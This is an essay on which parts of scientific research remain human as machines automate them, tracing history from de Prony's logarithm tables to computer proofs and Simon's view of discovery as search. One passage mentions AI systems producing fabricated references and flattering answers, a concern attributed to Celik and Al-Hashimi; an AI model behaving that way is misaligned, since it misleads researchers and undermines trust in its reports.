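# Automating scientific discovery: which parts of research remain human

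## The stages of research and what "distinctively human" can mean

Automating scientific discovery means using machines for research work that scientists and mathematicians used to do themselves, from arithmetic and record-keeping to proposing hypotheses, running experiments and proving theorems. Since the 1790s, people have handed parts of this work to clerks who followed fixed rules, and later to machines, and each time someone has named the part that would stay human. Today people most often name judgement, choosing problems and inventing concepts. Some researchers think machines will take these over too, or have begun to. Others think machines cannot. Still others think machines should not, which is a different claim, although all three groups may use the word "human" to make their point.

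### From a question to an accepted result

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide the core of a research project into four stages, in which a team generates a question, an idea and a design, and then runs a test. In their example, a search for a drug, the question arises because a protein in the body malfunctions and chemists know of no small molecule that binds to it. At the idea stage, the team combines what it already knows to choose a family of molecules that might contain a suitable one, and decides what will count as success. At the design stage, it generates particular molecules from that family. At the test stage, it measures in the laboratory how well a molecule binds. Real projects also return to earlier stages; for example, a chemist who finds every promising candidate toxic may go back to the idea stage and try another family, or drop the protein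 altogether.

The line between idea and design looks fussy, and for many purposes it matters little, as Agrawal and colleagues concede. It matters for automation. Both stages involve choosing from a search space, the set of all candidates that a procedure could examine, and both spaces are enormous. A team that knows *A* separate ideas can combine them in 2^*A* − 1 ways, which for 30 ideas is already more than a billion. But a team choosing molecules can often draw on plentiful data about earlier molecules that worked on related problems, and it has a clear measure of success. For ideas, the data are much thinner and the measure vaguer. Hence the economists' expectation that AI would help earliest with design. (They also multiply the productivities of the four stages together, so that one slow stage holds back the whole.)

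After a laboratory finds a molecule that binds, the team writes up the work, referees examine it, and other chemists decide whether to build on it. Mathematics has similar stages after the initial result. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists verification, exposition, acceptance by the community and finally canonicalisation, his word for reworking a result into the form in which a field teaches and uses it.

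### Judgement, problem selection and conceptual innovation

Agrawal and colleagues define judgement as a capacity to see and weigh "the practical and normative significance" of how things are or might be. People rely on it when no rule settles a question. Suppose the design stage yields two molecules, one that binds tightly but may damage the liver and another that binds less well but looks safe. A model can list the candidates that no other candidate beats on both binding and safety. Someone must still decide how much risk the benefit justifies, which more precise measurements will not settle.

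Some judgement is easier to check. When a chemist picks the three candidates worth pursuing from a list, her colleagues can see a year later whether she was right. Research taste is this skill at telling in advance which ideas will prove fruitful. A machine could in principle learn it from records of past successes and failures, but no such record contains the right answer to the question about the liver.

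Problem selection means deciding which question to work on. A biologist choosing which of many malfunctioning proteins to study may consider how many people have the disease, whether another laboratory is about to answer the question first, and who is paying for the work. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, rate the task as hard to automate, partly because it depends on the opinions of peers, news articles and funding announcements, which are scattered and sometimes untrustworthy. It also requires a view of what society needs. Problem selection draws on judgement but is distinct from it, since a chemist on an assigned project may show excellent judgement at every stage without having had any say in the question.

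Conceptual innovation means introducing a concept, definition or framework in which people can restate earlier questions. The drug project needs none, because the team works throughout with the concepts of protein, binding and target, which earlier researchers introduced. The mathematician Asvin G. (2025) gives a medical example of conceptual innovation in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*. Before the germ theory of disease, a doctor whose patient failed to improve learned almost nothing about why. Afterwards, the doctor could ask separately whether the bacterium was present, whether the drug killed it in a dish, and whether the patient's immune response was adequate, and each question had an answer.

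His simplest example is a puzzle about a plain eight-by-eight board with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Anyone who starts laying dominoes will fail, and will learn almost nothing from each failure because, for all they know, the next arrangement might work. But if the squares are coloured alternately black and white, every domino covers one square of each colour. The two missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, which means the dominoes can't cover the board. Colouring the squares let the solver rule out every arrangement at once by counting, without getting any better at placing dominoes.

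A concept is most useful when it applies beyond the problem that prompted it. In the eighteenth century, the people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could walk through the city crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the first and last on the route needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, so no such walk was possible. The same count settles the question for any city, and the vocabulary later developed from it (graphs, vertices, the degree of a vertex) let mathematicians ask questions that nobody could have stated in terms of bridges.

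Asvin G. contrasts this with what AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, does during a game. AlphaGo has learned which legal moves deserve attention and searches among them superbly, but the list of legal moves stays the same. The contrast is good but not entirely clean, because he grants that an experienced solver comes to the chessboard with a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for what to try first. When every attempt fails, the solver looks for some quantity that the attempts cannot change. Someone who thinks all discovery is search will reply that the solver searched among such quantities and found one. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, listed "new Conceptions" and "new Combinations of old ones" as alternatives. Agrawal and colleagues' own figure of 2^*A* − 1 includes only the combinations. Much of the disagreement between the rival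 camps is about whether new conceptions are something further or are combinations at a finer grain.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Much of the argument over the idea stage uses the vocabulary of Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who spent 32 years as a scientist with the US Coast and Geodetic Survey. Logicians before him commonly sorted arguments into deductive and inductive. Peirce separated out a third kind, abduction, which he reached by rearranging the parts of a syllogism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* illustrates the rearrangement with balls drawn from an urn.

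Suppose a bakery cuts a cross into every loaf. A customer who knows this, and knows that the loaf in her bag comes from there, can be sure by deduction that it has a cross without looking. A newcomer who doesn't know the custom buys a dozen loaves and finds a cross on each. He concludes by induction, reasoning from a sample to the whole, that all the bakery's loaves have one, but the thirteenth loaf might not. Someone else finds a loaf with a cross on her kitchen table and explains it by abduction, guessing that her flatmate has been to the bakery, but he may have baked it himself.

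Peirce later turned the three kinds of inference into phases of scientific method. A researcher notices something surprising and guesses at an explanation (abduction), works out what else would have to be true if the guess were right (deduction), and runs experiments to test those predictions (induction, by then Peirce's word for all testing). If the predictions fail, the researcher guesses again. Peirce wanted scientists to choose the guesses and experiments that would remove the most uncertainty for the least time and money. He called this the economy of research and worked out parts of it mathematically, which suggests that at least some of problem selection can be calculated.

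*Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) applies the scheme to economics. An economist uses abduction to choose a model's assumptions and deduction to derive conclusions from them.

Peirce held that only abduction introduces new ideas, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's pattern of reasoning doesn't explain how people come up with hypotheses. The pattern starts from a surprising fact, adds that the fact would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. The reasoner must already have thought of the hypothesis to use it in the second step, so the pattern only describes how people come to take it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* notes that philosophers today mostly use the word for a still later stage, in which theories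 are assessed by how well they explain the evidence and the best explanation is preferred. A claim that machines can do abduction may therefore mean that they rank hypotheses someone supplied or that they produce hypotheses nobody had thought of, and an experiment showing that they can rank hypotheses is not evidence that they can produce them.

### Capability, comparative advantage and purpose

Someone who calls problem selection distinctively human may mean that machines cannot do it. That is a claim about capability, and a machine that chose problems well would refute it.

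Or the speaker may mean that people should keep choosing problems because that is the best use of their time. This is an argument from comparative advantage, and it can hold even when the machine is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either screen 100 molecules or assess 2 research questions, while a scientist can either screen 1 molecule or assess 1 question. In the time it takes to assess one question, the system could have screened 50 molecules, and the scientist only 1. A laboratory that needs both kinds of work should therefore give the questions to the scientist first. The argument depends on machine time being scarce. If the laboratory can run as many copies of the system as it likes for next to nothing, it can have the system assess the questions too without screening fewer molecules.

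Agrawal and colleagues come close to this position, though they assume it more than they argue for it. They assume that people will keep an advantage for about ten years in some tasks, mostly those where data are sparse and judgement matters. They allow that AI may eventually match human judgement. Their assumption is partly about capability too, since they expect these tasks to stay hard for AI, and faster progress than they expected would weaken it.

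A task can also be distinctively human because it counts as done only if people do it. A program might predict guilt more accurately than any jury, for example, and still not have delivered a verdict. In science, the claim takes two forms, one about authority and one about purpose. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) make the argument about authority in *The Socratic PAUSE*, writing that a valid deduction or a confirmed prediction still leaves questions that call for accountable human judgement, whether a researcher or an AI system produced it. Tao makes the argument about purpose when he says that people should regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked every step. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work, whose product is human understanding.

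How much weight these arguments carry depends on the field. A patient who needs a drug may not care whether anybody understands how the molecule was found, so the argument from purpose counts for little there, but she has good reason to want somebody to be accountable for the risk. Musslick and colleagues similarly see a stronger case for automation in the applied sciences and engineering, where people mainly want prediction and control, than in basic science, where human understanding may be the aim.

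Evidence about what machines can do does not bear on the claims about authority and purpose. Suppose that for ten years an AI system chose which proteins to work on, and its choices led to more useful drugs than any team's. That would refute the claim that machines cannot select problems. Scientists might still be the ones who should choose, if machine time were scarce and better spent on molecules. A health service might also still insist that publicly accountable people decide which diseases get funding. Tao bases his whole essay on this separation. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon perform a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and says that evidence for or against this assumption has no bearing on his subject, the goals of mathematics. Likewise, a good argument that people *ought* to choose the problems is not evidence that machines would choose badly.

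Some arguments that seem to be about human authority depend on machines making errors. Musslick and colleagues describe a "paradox of automation", in which human oversight matters more as a system becomes more efficient, because errors can build on one another. They add that flawless automation would need no oversight, so this case for keeping people in charge weakens as machines make fewer errors. One test of whether an argument is about authority is whether the person making it would still object to a machine that never erred. Tao would, and Celik and Al-Hashimi would in part. Better systems might fix the fabricated references and flattering answers that worry Celik and Al-Hashimi, but would not resolve their concern about who takes responsibility.

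### The position in December 2026

By December 2026, claims that only humans could do certain parts of research had become much weaker. AI systems proposed hypotheses, found the relevant literature, designed experiments and wrote the code to analyse them, and laboratory tests had confirmed some of their predictions. Automated laboratories combined AI-driven design with robots that ran the experiments. In mathematics, AI had refuted long-standing conjectures and solved long-open problems, and was producing proofs faster than mathematicians could check them. Celik and Al-Hashimi find that AI contributes at every step between observation, theory and test, but unevenly, with checking and understanding lagging behind.

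There are four competing views of which parts of research will remain human. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon held that all discovery is search, in which scientists use heuristics to narrow an enormous space of candidates. On this view, a machine with good enough heuristics can do the same. In *LLMs Can't Jump*, as Celik and Al-Hashimi summarise it, Zahavy argues that large language models generalise well and deduce increasingly well, but cannot get from experience to new concepts or principles. Tao and others start from the purposes of research, and hold that people must set its goals and understand its results however capable machines become. Economists such as Agrawal and colleagues expect that as AI makes search cheaper, human judgement will become the scarce input on which the pace of science depends.

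## Where the line was drawn from logarithm tables to computer proofs

### De Prony's table workshop

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony split an enormous calculation into a part for mathematicians and a part for people who only had to add and subtract. The revolutionary government was introducing the metric system, which divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so it needed new trigonometric tables. It told de Prony, who ran the national land-survey office, to compute them, along with the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000, to 14 or 15 decimal places. Astronomers, surveyors and navigators constantly looked up logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition.

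In *On the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometric Tables* (1824), de Prony recalled that he could not have lived long enough to finish the tables by the older methods. Then, in a second-hand bookshop, he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making, which describes how much more workers produce when each does only a few steps. He decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms in the same way.

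Four or five eminent mathematicians worked out the formulas and some fundamental numbers for de Prony's tables. Seven or eight calculators who knew some analysis used the formulas to calculate the top line of each hundred-line sheet. Seventy or eighty people filled in the remaining 99 lines, each doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. De Prony reckoned that at most 1 per cent of the 2.3 million numbers in the tables came directly from formulas, and the rest from this adding and subtracting.

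The method of differences let them do this without multiplication. A simple example is x² + x + 41, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage later used to test his first calculating engine.

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between one value and the next. Subtracting the formula for x from the formula for x + 1 leaves 2x + 2, so the gap grows by 2 at every step, and the second difference is always 2. Someone who has only the top line can therefore continue the table for as long as the paper lasts. Adding the first difference to the value gives 41 + 2 = 43, and adding the second difference to the first gives 2 + 2 = 4. Then 43 + 4 = 47, and so on. The worker never squares anything and need not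 know that there is a formula. (For one isolated value, say at x = 1,000, multiplying is much quicker. The method pays when somebody wants the whole table.)

Logarithms are harder because none of their differences is exactly constant, but the higher differences are tiny. Near 10,000, the common logarithms of consecutive whole numbers differ by about 0.0000434, and the second difference is about ten thousand times smaller. De Prony's workers used up to five orders of differences and took fresh starting values from the calculators every 200 steps, before the errors grew too large.

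De Prony called the additions purely mechanical and noticed that the least intelligent workers made the fewest mistakes. He thought the analysis was the part that needed a mind. In *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, Peaucelle (2012) went through the surviving pay sheets and found eight mathematicians and about fifteen calculators in the first round of work. The entire survey office's payroll peaked at 76, so the seventy or eighty adders can't all have worked there at once.

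The results were also less reliable than de Prony later claimed. After errors came to light in 1795, he had his staff calculate everything again, which took more than two years. Peaucelle points out that they could have caught the addition errors with far less work by calculating the last value of each run separately and comparing the results. An examiner who studied the manuscripts in 1858 also found that somebody had misused the discretion that even addition allowed, by adjusting the final differences in some runs to agree with the start of the next.

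In 1797 the government ran short of money and cut the office by about half. Twelve calculators and three mathematicians were among those who lost their jobs. No machine displaced any of the office's workers. The great tables stayed in manuscript until the French army's geographical service published a shortened version in 1891.

### Babbage's engines, Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Babbage concluded that if people could do the additions without understanding them, a machine could do them too. In an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, he went through de Prony's staff and worked out which workers an engine would still need. One or two mathematicians would be enough, since the formulas were already in print. The calculators who produced starting values would stay but have less to do, because a machine could run three or four times as far before needing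 new ones. The engine would replace all the adders, and if it also set the type, it would replace the copyists. Babbage estimated that the staff would fall from 96 people to 12. His small working model had already produced up to 44 digits a minute, a pace he thought few copyists could keep up for hours.

Babbage wanted to avoid errors as well as save labour. A friend had shown him a set of astronomical tables with corrections to more than five hundred errors. He did not assume that a machine would be infallible. As *Automatic Computation*, a study of his methods, explains, he thought he had to design security devices to guarantee the results.

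Ten years later Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), drew a general principle from de Prony's workshop. Dividing labour, whether mental or manual, lets an employer buy for each step "precisely that quantity of skill and knowledge which is required for it". A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel, which somebody else will do for sixpence, and an accomplished mathematician should not spend his time on sums. Babbage drew this line by cost, since the mathematician is able to do the sums himself.

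Work on the full-sized Difference Engine stopped in 1833, with the machine unfinished. Babbage turned to the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose machine that would take its instructions from punched cards, but he never completed that either. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, and added notes much longer than the article. Note G sets out, step by step, how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears throughout mathematics. In the same note, she warned that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, including following an analysis, but could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

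This was accurate about the machine Babbage had designed. But Lovelace expected the engine to change people's work as well as take over their sums, because rearranging mathematics to suit it would give them new insight into the mathematics itself.

Alan Turing gave Ada Lovelace several replies of uneven quality in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He granted that she had no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, but said it did not follow that no machine could. Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any digital computer. If some digital computer could learn to think for itself, the Analytical Engine could in principle do so too.

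Others had turned Lovelace's remark into the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known principles. He answered the complaint that machines never surprise anyone by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This is a weak answer to Lovelace, because a clerk may be surprised by the total of a column of figures without thinking the column was creative. Turing made a stronger point when he added that people who know the rules don't automatically know everything that follows from them.

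Turing's best reply to Lovelace comes at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside. Lovelace held that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, but people would know how to order this machine to learn without knowing how to order it to do what it had learned. A defender of Lovelace can still say that people choose what to teach, but that is a smaller claim than hers.

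### The human computers

In 1950, when "computer" was still a job title, Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human one, who follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail".

People looked down on calculation well before machines could do it. In 1757 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues divided up the work of calculating when Halley's Comet would return, and their prediction was about ten times as accurate as Halley's own. Jean d'Alembert, himself an astronomer, called their calculations more "laborious than deep" (quoted in The New Atlantis from David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human*).

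The job could still lead to a career in astronomy. Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and spent his first day calculating positions of Mercury from eight in the morning until eight at night. He later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, includes his story in a history of how calculation lost its standing as intellectual work between about 1800 and 1970. Early in that period, people took a child's gift for mental arithmetic as a sign of mathematical genius, as they had with Gauss. By the end of the nineteenth century, mental arithmetic had become a vaudeville act. The psychologist Alfred Binet pitted a calculating prodigy against four department-store cashiers, and the best cashier beat him at multiplying small numbers.

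Machines came late to scientific calculation. A reliable commercial calculator existed from 1820 but did not catch on until the 1870s, and the British Nautical Almanac, which published the tables sailors used to navigate, began to rely on machines only around 1930. The machines did not save labour at first. The almanac's superintendent, Leslie Comrie, wanted to lease a punched-card machine for calculating positions of the Moon. He put the cost at £607, compared with £500 a year for the old method, and the staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards.

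The new methods eventually proved at least 20 per cent cheaper, but they also created a good deal of preparatory work. Comrie's predecessors could tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the printer's copy four or five months later. Comrie had to split the same job among six or seven people, with 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and he reckoned that preparing work for the machines and their operators took 20 or 30 per cent of the total effort. Daston argues that de Prony's seven or eight calculators, who turned formulas into long lists of additions, are the real ancestors of this kind of work, and eventually of computer programming.

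But the new jobs went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. The almanac had sent piecework to retired staff, clergymen and teachers, who calculated at home with logarithms. It now hired unmarried women at lower pay to operate machines in an office, under supervision. The work was still drudgery. Punching cards and watching for mistakes demanded so much attention that the accounting chief of a French railway limited his operators to six and a half hours a day.

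Human computing employed the most people shortly before it disappeared. From 1938, a relief project for the unemployed in New York had hundreds of people calculating mathematical tables by hand, and Grier describes how it assigned many of them a single operation, such as addition. During the Second World War, the US Army employed human computers to calculate the paths of shells, then chose six of them, all women, to program ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Some of NASA's human computers also became programmers. By about 1970 the job had disappeared, and "computer" meant a machine.

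### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie had posed the problem in 1852. Theirs was the first proof of a famous theorem to depend on a computer calculation that no one could check by hand.

The proof of the four colour theorem starts by supposing that some maps need five colours, and takes one with as few countries as possible. Such a map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its three neighbours would use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Mathematicians call such an arrangement reducible. In 1879 Alfred Kempe also dealt correctly with a country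 that has four neighbours. Every map contains a country with five or fewer, so only the case of five remained. Kempe believed he had settled that too, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument.

Appel and Haken replaced that one difficult case with more than 1,800 larger arrangements, later cut to just under 1,500. They had to show that the list was unavoidable, meaning that any smallest counterexample must contain an arrangement on it. To do this, they gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By Euler's formula, the charges on a map where three countries meet at every corner add up to 12. They then moved charge between countries according to several hundred rules. Moving charge doesn't change the total, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. They worked through every way this could happen and found that each led to an arrangement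 on the list.

They did this part by hand, with Haken's daughter helping to check hundreds of pages of diagrams. The computer showed that every arrangement on the list was reducible. If an arrangement has 14 countries around its edge, that ring can be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways, and the program had to show how to handle them all. The whole check took more than a thousand hours.

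In the published proof, people supplied the argument and the machine supplied the cases. The division was less clear during the work. Appel and Haken later wrote that their program had begun to combine the tricks they had given it into strategies they would not have thought of. The program eliminated no occupation, though it spared a few mathematicians from testing arrangements for reducibility by hand.

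The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that nobody could survey the proof. A mathematician can normally check a proof line by line. No one can do that for the reducibility check, so anyone who accepts the theorem is trusting that the computer and its program worked, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought there were better grounds for trusting a computer than for trusting Simon, but that those grounds were empirical. He concluded that if the four-colour theorem counts as proved, mathematicians have changed what they mean by proof.

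Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, mathematicians had found a new way to check proofs, and the concept of proof was unchanged. Human checking is also fallible, and Kempe's flawed proof was accepted for eleven years. Later work greatly reduced the doubts about reliability. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had turned it into a formal proof, in which a small, well-tested program checks every step, though readers still have to trust that program. None of this work made it easier to understand *why* four colours suffice, so that complaint about the 1976 proof largely stands.

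### The Robbins conjecture

Twenty years after the four-colour theorem, a computer found the argument itself. In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins had wondered whether three simple laws were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the laws say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third, writing + for "or" and n for "not", is

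n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra obeys the three laws. Robbins could not prove the converse, that anything obeying them must be a Boolean algebra, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students. Decades later Steve Winker, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, made the problem easier by showing that it would be enough to prove that there are always two elements c and d for which n(c + d) = n(c).

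William McCune, also at Argonne, gave this target to EQP, a program he had written for proving theorems about equations. EQP starts from the given equations and substitutes one into another to obtain new ones. It simplifies the results, discards any that are too long, and repeats the process, usually with the shortest equation it has not yet used. McCune chose settings such as the maximum length, but he did not suggest any steps of the proof. In October 1996, after about eight days of searching, the program reached an equation that completed the proof. The Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, had also proved theorems, but people had proved those long before.

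The proof was only a page or so long, and mathematicians could check it by hand, so Tymoczko's complaint did not apply. But it was hard to follow, because the intermediate equations are strings of nested n's with no visible plan. The mathematician Louis Kauffman later rewrote the proof in his own notation so that people could understand it. Gina Kolata reported in *The New York Times* that people would have called the proof creative had a human thought of it, which moved the line from the quality of the proof to whether a human had produced it.

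### Whether past retreats predict future ones

If the cases are alike, this history makes it reasonable to believe that the line will probably retreat again, but it is weak evidence that the line will always retreat. Suppose someone counts four retreats: de Prony's additions, the longer calculations of the human computers, the four-colour case check and the Robbins proof. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way of estimating the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts, for someone who starts with no idea of how common success is. It gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or five in six, for the next retreat. The chance that the next ten attempts all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 11), or one in three, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of future attempts grows. Someone convinced from the start that machines can do everything would get a higher number, but mostly because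 of that conviction.

A stronger version of the argument is based on how people drew the lines. They generally reasoned from what the machines of their day could do, or from nobody knowing how to write down rules for a task. Lovelace's remark was true of every machine she knew about. Before 1996, all the evidence also supported the claim that only mathematicians could settle open questions like Robbins's. This kind of reasoning has been a poor guide to what later machines could do, yet people still apply it to choosing problems and inventing concepts. People have also rarely taken back a task once machines could do it cheaply and well. This history doesn't establish that machines will choose problems well, but it removes a popular reason for thinking they won't.

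One reply is that the cases are selected, because histories of automation cover tasks that somebody managed to automate. In every case above, people chose the question, whether a revolutionary government, Guthrie or Robbins, and people also supplied the main concepts, such as logarithms and reducibility. Nobody tried to have a machine do either, so these cases don't show whether a machine could have. A fair count would also include predictions that came far too early. Babbage proposed in 1822 to do without 84 of 96 human calculators, yet as Daston notes, a survey of calculating machines in 1933 still found that most scientific calculation was done "mentally", with writing and tables. This reply seriously weakens the generalisation, but it has less force against the stronger version, which requires only that people have often been wrong for the same reason.

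Daston's history suggests another reply, that people changed the tasks before machines took them over. De Prony had already reduced calculation to additions that required no knowledge of logarithms. The French railway's accounting chief had a motto for the procedure, "First organize, then mechanize". Machines took over what was left after people had removed most of the discretion, which is less than the young Gauss was doing in his head. Afterwards people stopped regarding calculation as a sign of intelligence. Anyone who downgrades each task as soon as a machine can do it will always be able to say that no machine has crossed a line that mattered. The Robbins conjecture is a problem for the reply that people changed the tasks first, because although Winker had made the target easier, EQP still answered the question that Tarski had failed to answer.

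New human tasks also kept appearing. Comrie's instructions, the programming of ENIAC and Kauffman's rewriting all arose because a machine had taken over other work. Mechanical calculation did not leave mathematicians with nothing to do, though someone in 1822 might have predicted it would. But the new tasks did not always last. Card-punching was new human work in the 1930s, and people no longer do it, just as they no longer do the additions. Nothing in this record shows that new work for people must appear as fast as the old disappears, or that it will be as interesting.

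These cases give some reason to expect machines to take over a task sooner when its results are easier to check. De Prony's staff could have checked a run of additions by calculating its last value separately, as Babbage intended to do with his engine. Mathematicians could check EQP's proof line by line. The four-colour calculation was the only one of these results that people could not practically check by hand, and it caused the longest argument. The choice of a research problem is much harder to check than any of these, since it may take years to learn whether the choice was good, and even then nobody knows what the alternatives would have yielded. This is a reason to expect machines to take over problem selection later than proof search, but not to think they never will.

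## The view that all discovery is search

Herbert Simon (1916–2001), a Nobel laureate in economics, spent much of his career writing programs that imitate human thinking. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987), he argued that discovery needs no theory of its own, because scientists use the same general processes as a chess player choosing a move or a doctor making a diagnosis. Mostly, they search through possibilities using heuristics. Insight, to him, is ordinary recognition, as when a doctor sees a rash and thinks of measles. He thought people could either drop words such as "judgment" and "genius" or define them in equally ordinary terms.

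Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, admitted that scientific research, unlike a puzzle, can involve many people over many years and often has vague goals. Darwin had no definite target, whereas someone working out how to ferry missionaries and cannibals across a river knows exactly what would count as success. Simon and his colleagues answered that people break large, vague problems into smaller ones, and that solving the smaller ones may take no special kind of thinking.

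They also reversed the usual picture of genius. Experts on familiar ground recognise a problem and apply a powerful method made for it, while novices try something, back up and try again. Scientists in unexplored territory can't have methods made for it, so revolutionary science should look more like a novice's work than an expert's.

### Whether discovery has a logic

Most philosophers of science in the mid-twentieth century thought that how people come up with theories was outside their field. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a theory, from the context of justification, in which people assess the evidence for it. Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in 1934. He thought that how an idea occurs to someone might interest psychologists, but that only the idea itself can be analysed logically. Reichenbach was less strict than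 many who borrowed his terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he thought that discoverers often follow the principle of induction, but he considered this a fact about psychology.

The distinction has merit. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and chemists could test the structure without considering the dream. But some ways of looking for ideas may still be better than others.

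Simon made this point in "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" (1973), where he found it odd that Popper denied, near the start of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that such a logic exists. Simon separated finding a pattern in existing data from predicting that the pattern will continue. Someone who wants a short description of the letters ABMCDMEFM could write out every possible rule and test each in turn. Or she could look for letters that recur at regular intervals, notice that every third letter is M, and then see that the others are in alphabetical order. The second method needs far fewer trials, so anyone who wants a description should prefer it. Simon thought that a logic of discovery only had to provide standards of this kind for comparing methods. Such standards don't guarantee success or establish whether the next letter will be G.

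This is a good answer to the claim that we can say nothing general about which ways of finding ideas are better. Popper could still reply that somebody first had to think of looking for repetition and alphabetical order. Even so, Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, credits Simon's proposal with prompting philosophers to investigate discovery again.

### The Logic Theorist and a ten-year forecast

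Simon's case rested mainly on computer programs. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

The program's proof of "if p implies not-p, then not-p", one of its simplest, shows how it worked. The program looked for an axiom it could turn into the target by replacing one expression with another, and found "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof. When no replacement worked, the program could look for a known theorem in which some other statement implied the target, and try to prove that other statement instead. It saved time by concentrating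 on theorems that resembled the target.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that one proof was more elegant than theirs, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined a short article listing the program as a co-author.

The logician Hao Wang thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon had used a needlessly heavy method in the Logic Theorist and still fallen short. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes Wang's own program, which removed "and", "or", "not" and "implies" from a formula one at a time until only single letters remained and the answer was obvious. Each step makes the formula simpler, so the procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample. The program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, including the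 time for reading them in and printing the results. It took about 3 seconds to prove a theorem that had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, and 6 seconds to prove another that the Logic Theorist had given up on after 23 minutes, though the two programs ran on different computers.

Wang conceded that comparing his method with the Logic Theorist's might look unfair, because Simon and his colleagues wanted to learn how people find proofs, and people don't do it Wang's way. But anyone who wants machines to make discoveries has no reason to insist on human methods where a better one exists. Wang thought heuristics should wait for harder cases, such as number theory, where no efficient general procedure was available. Most research also lacks such a procedure, so his result counted more against the Logic Theorist than against Simon's general view.

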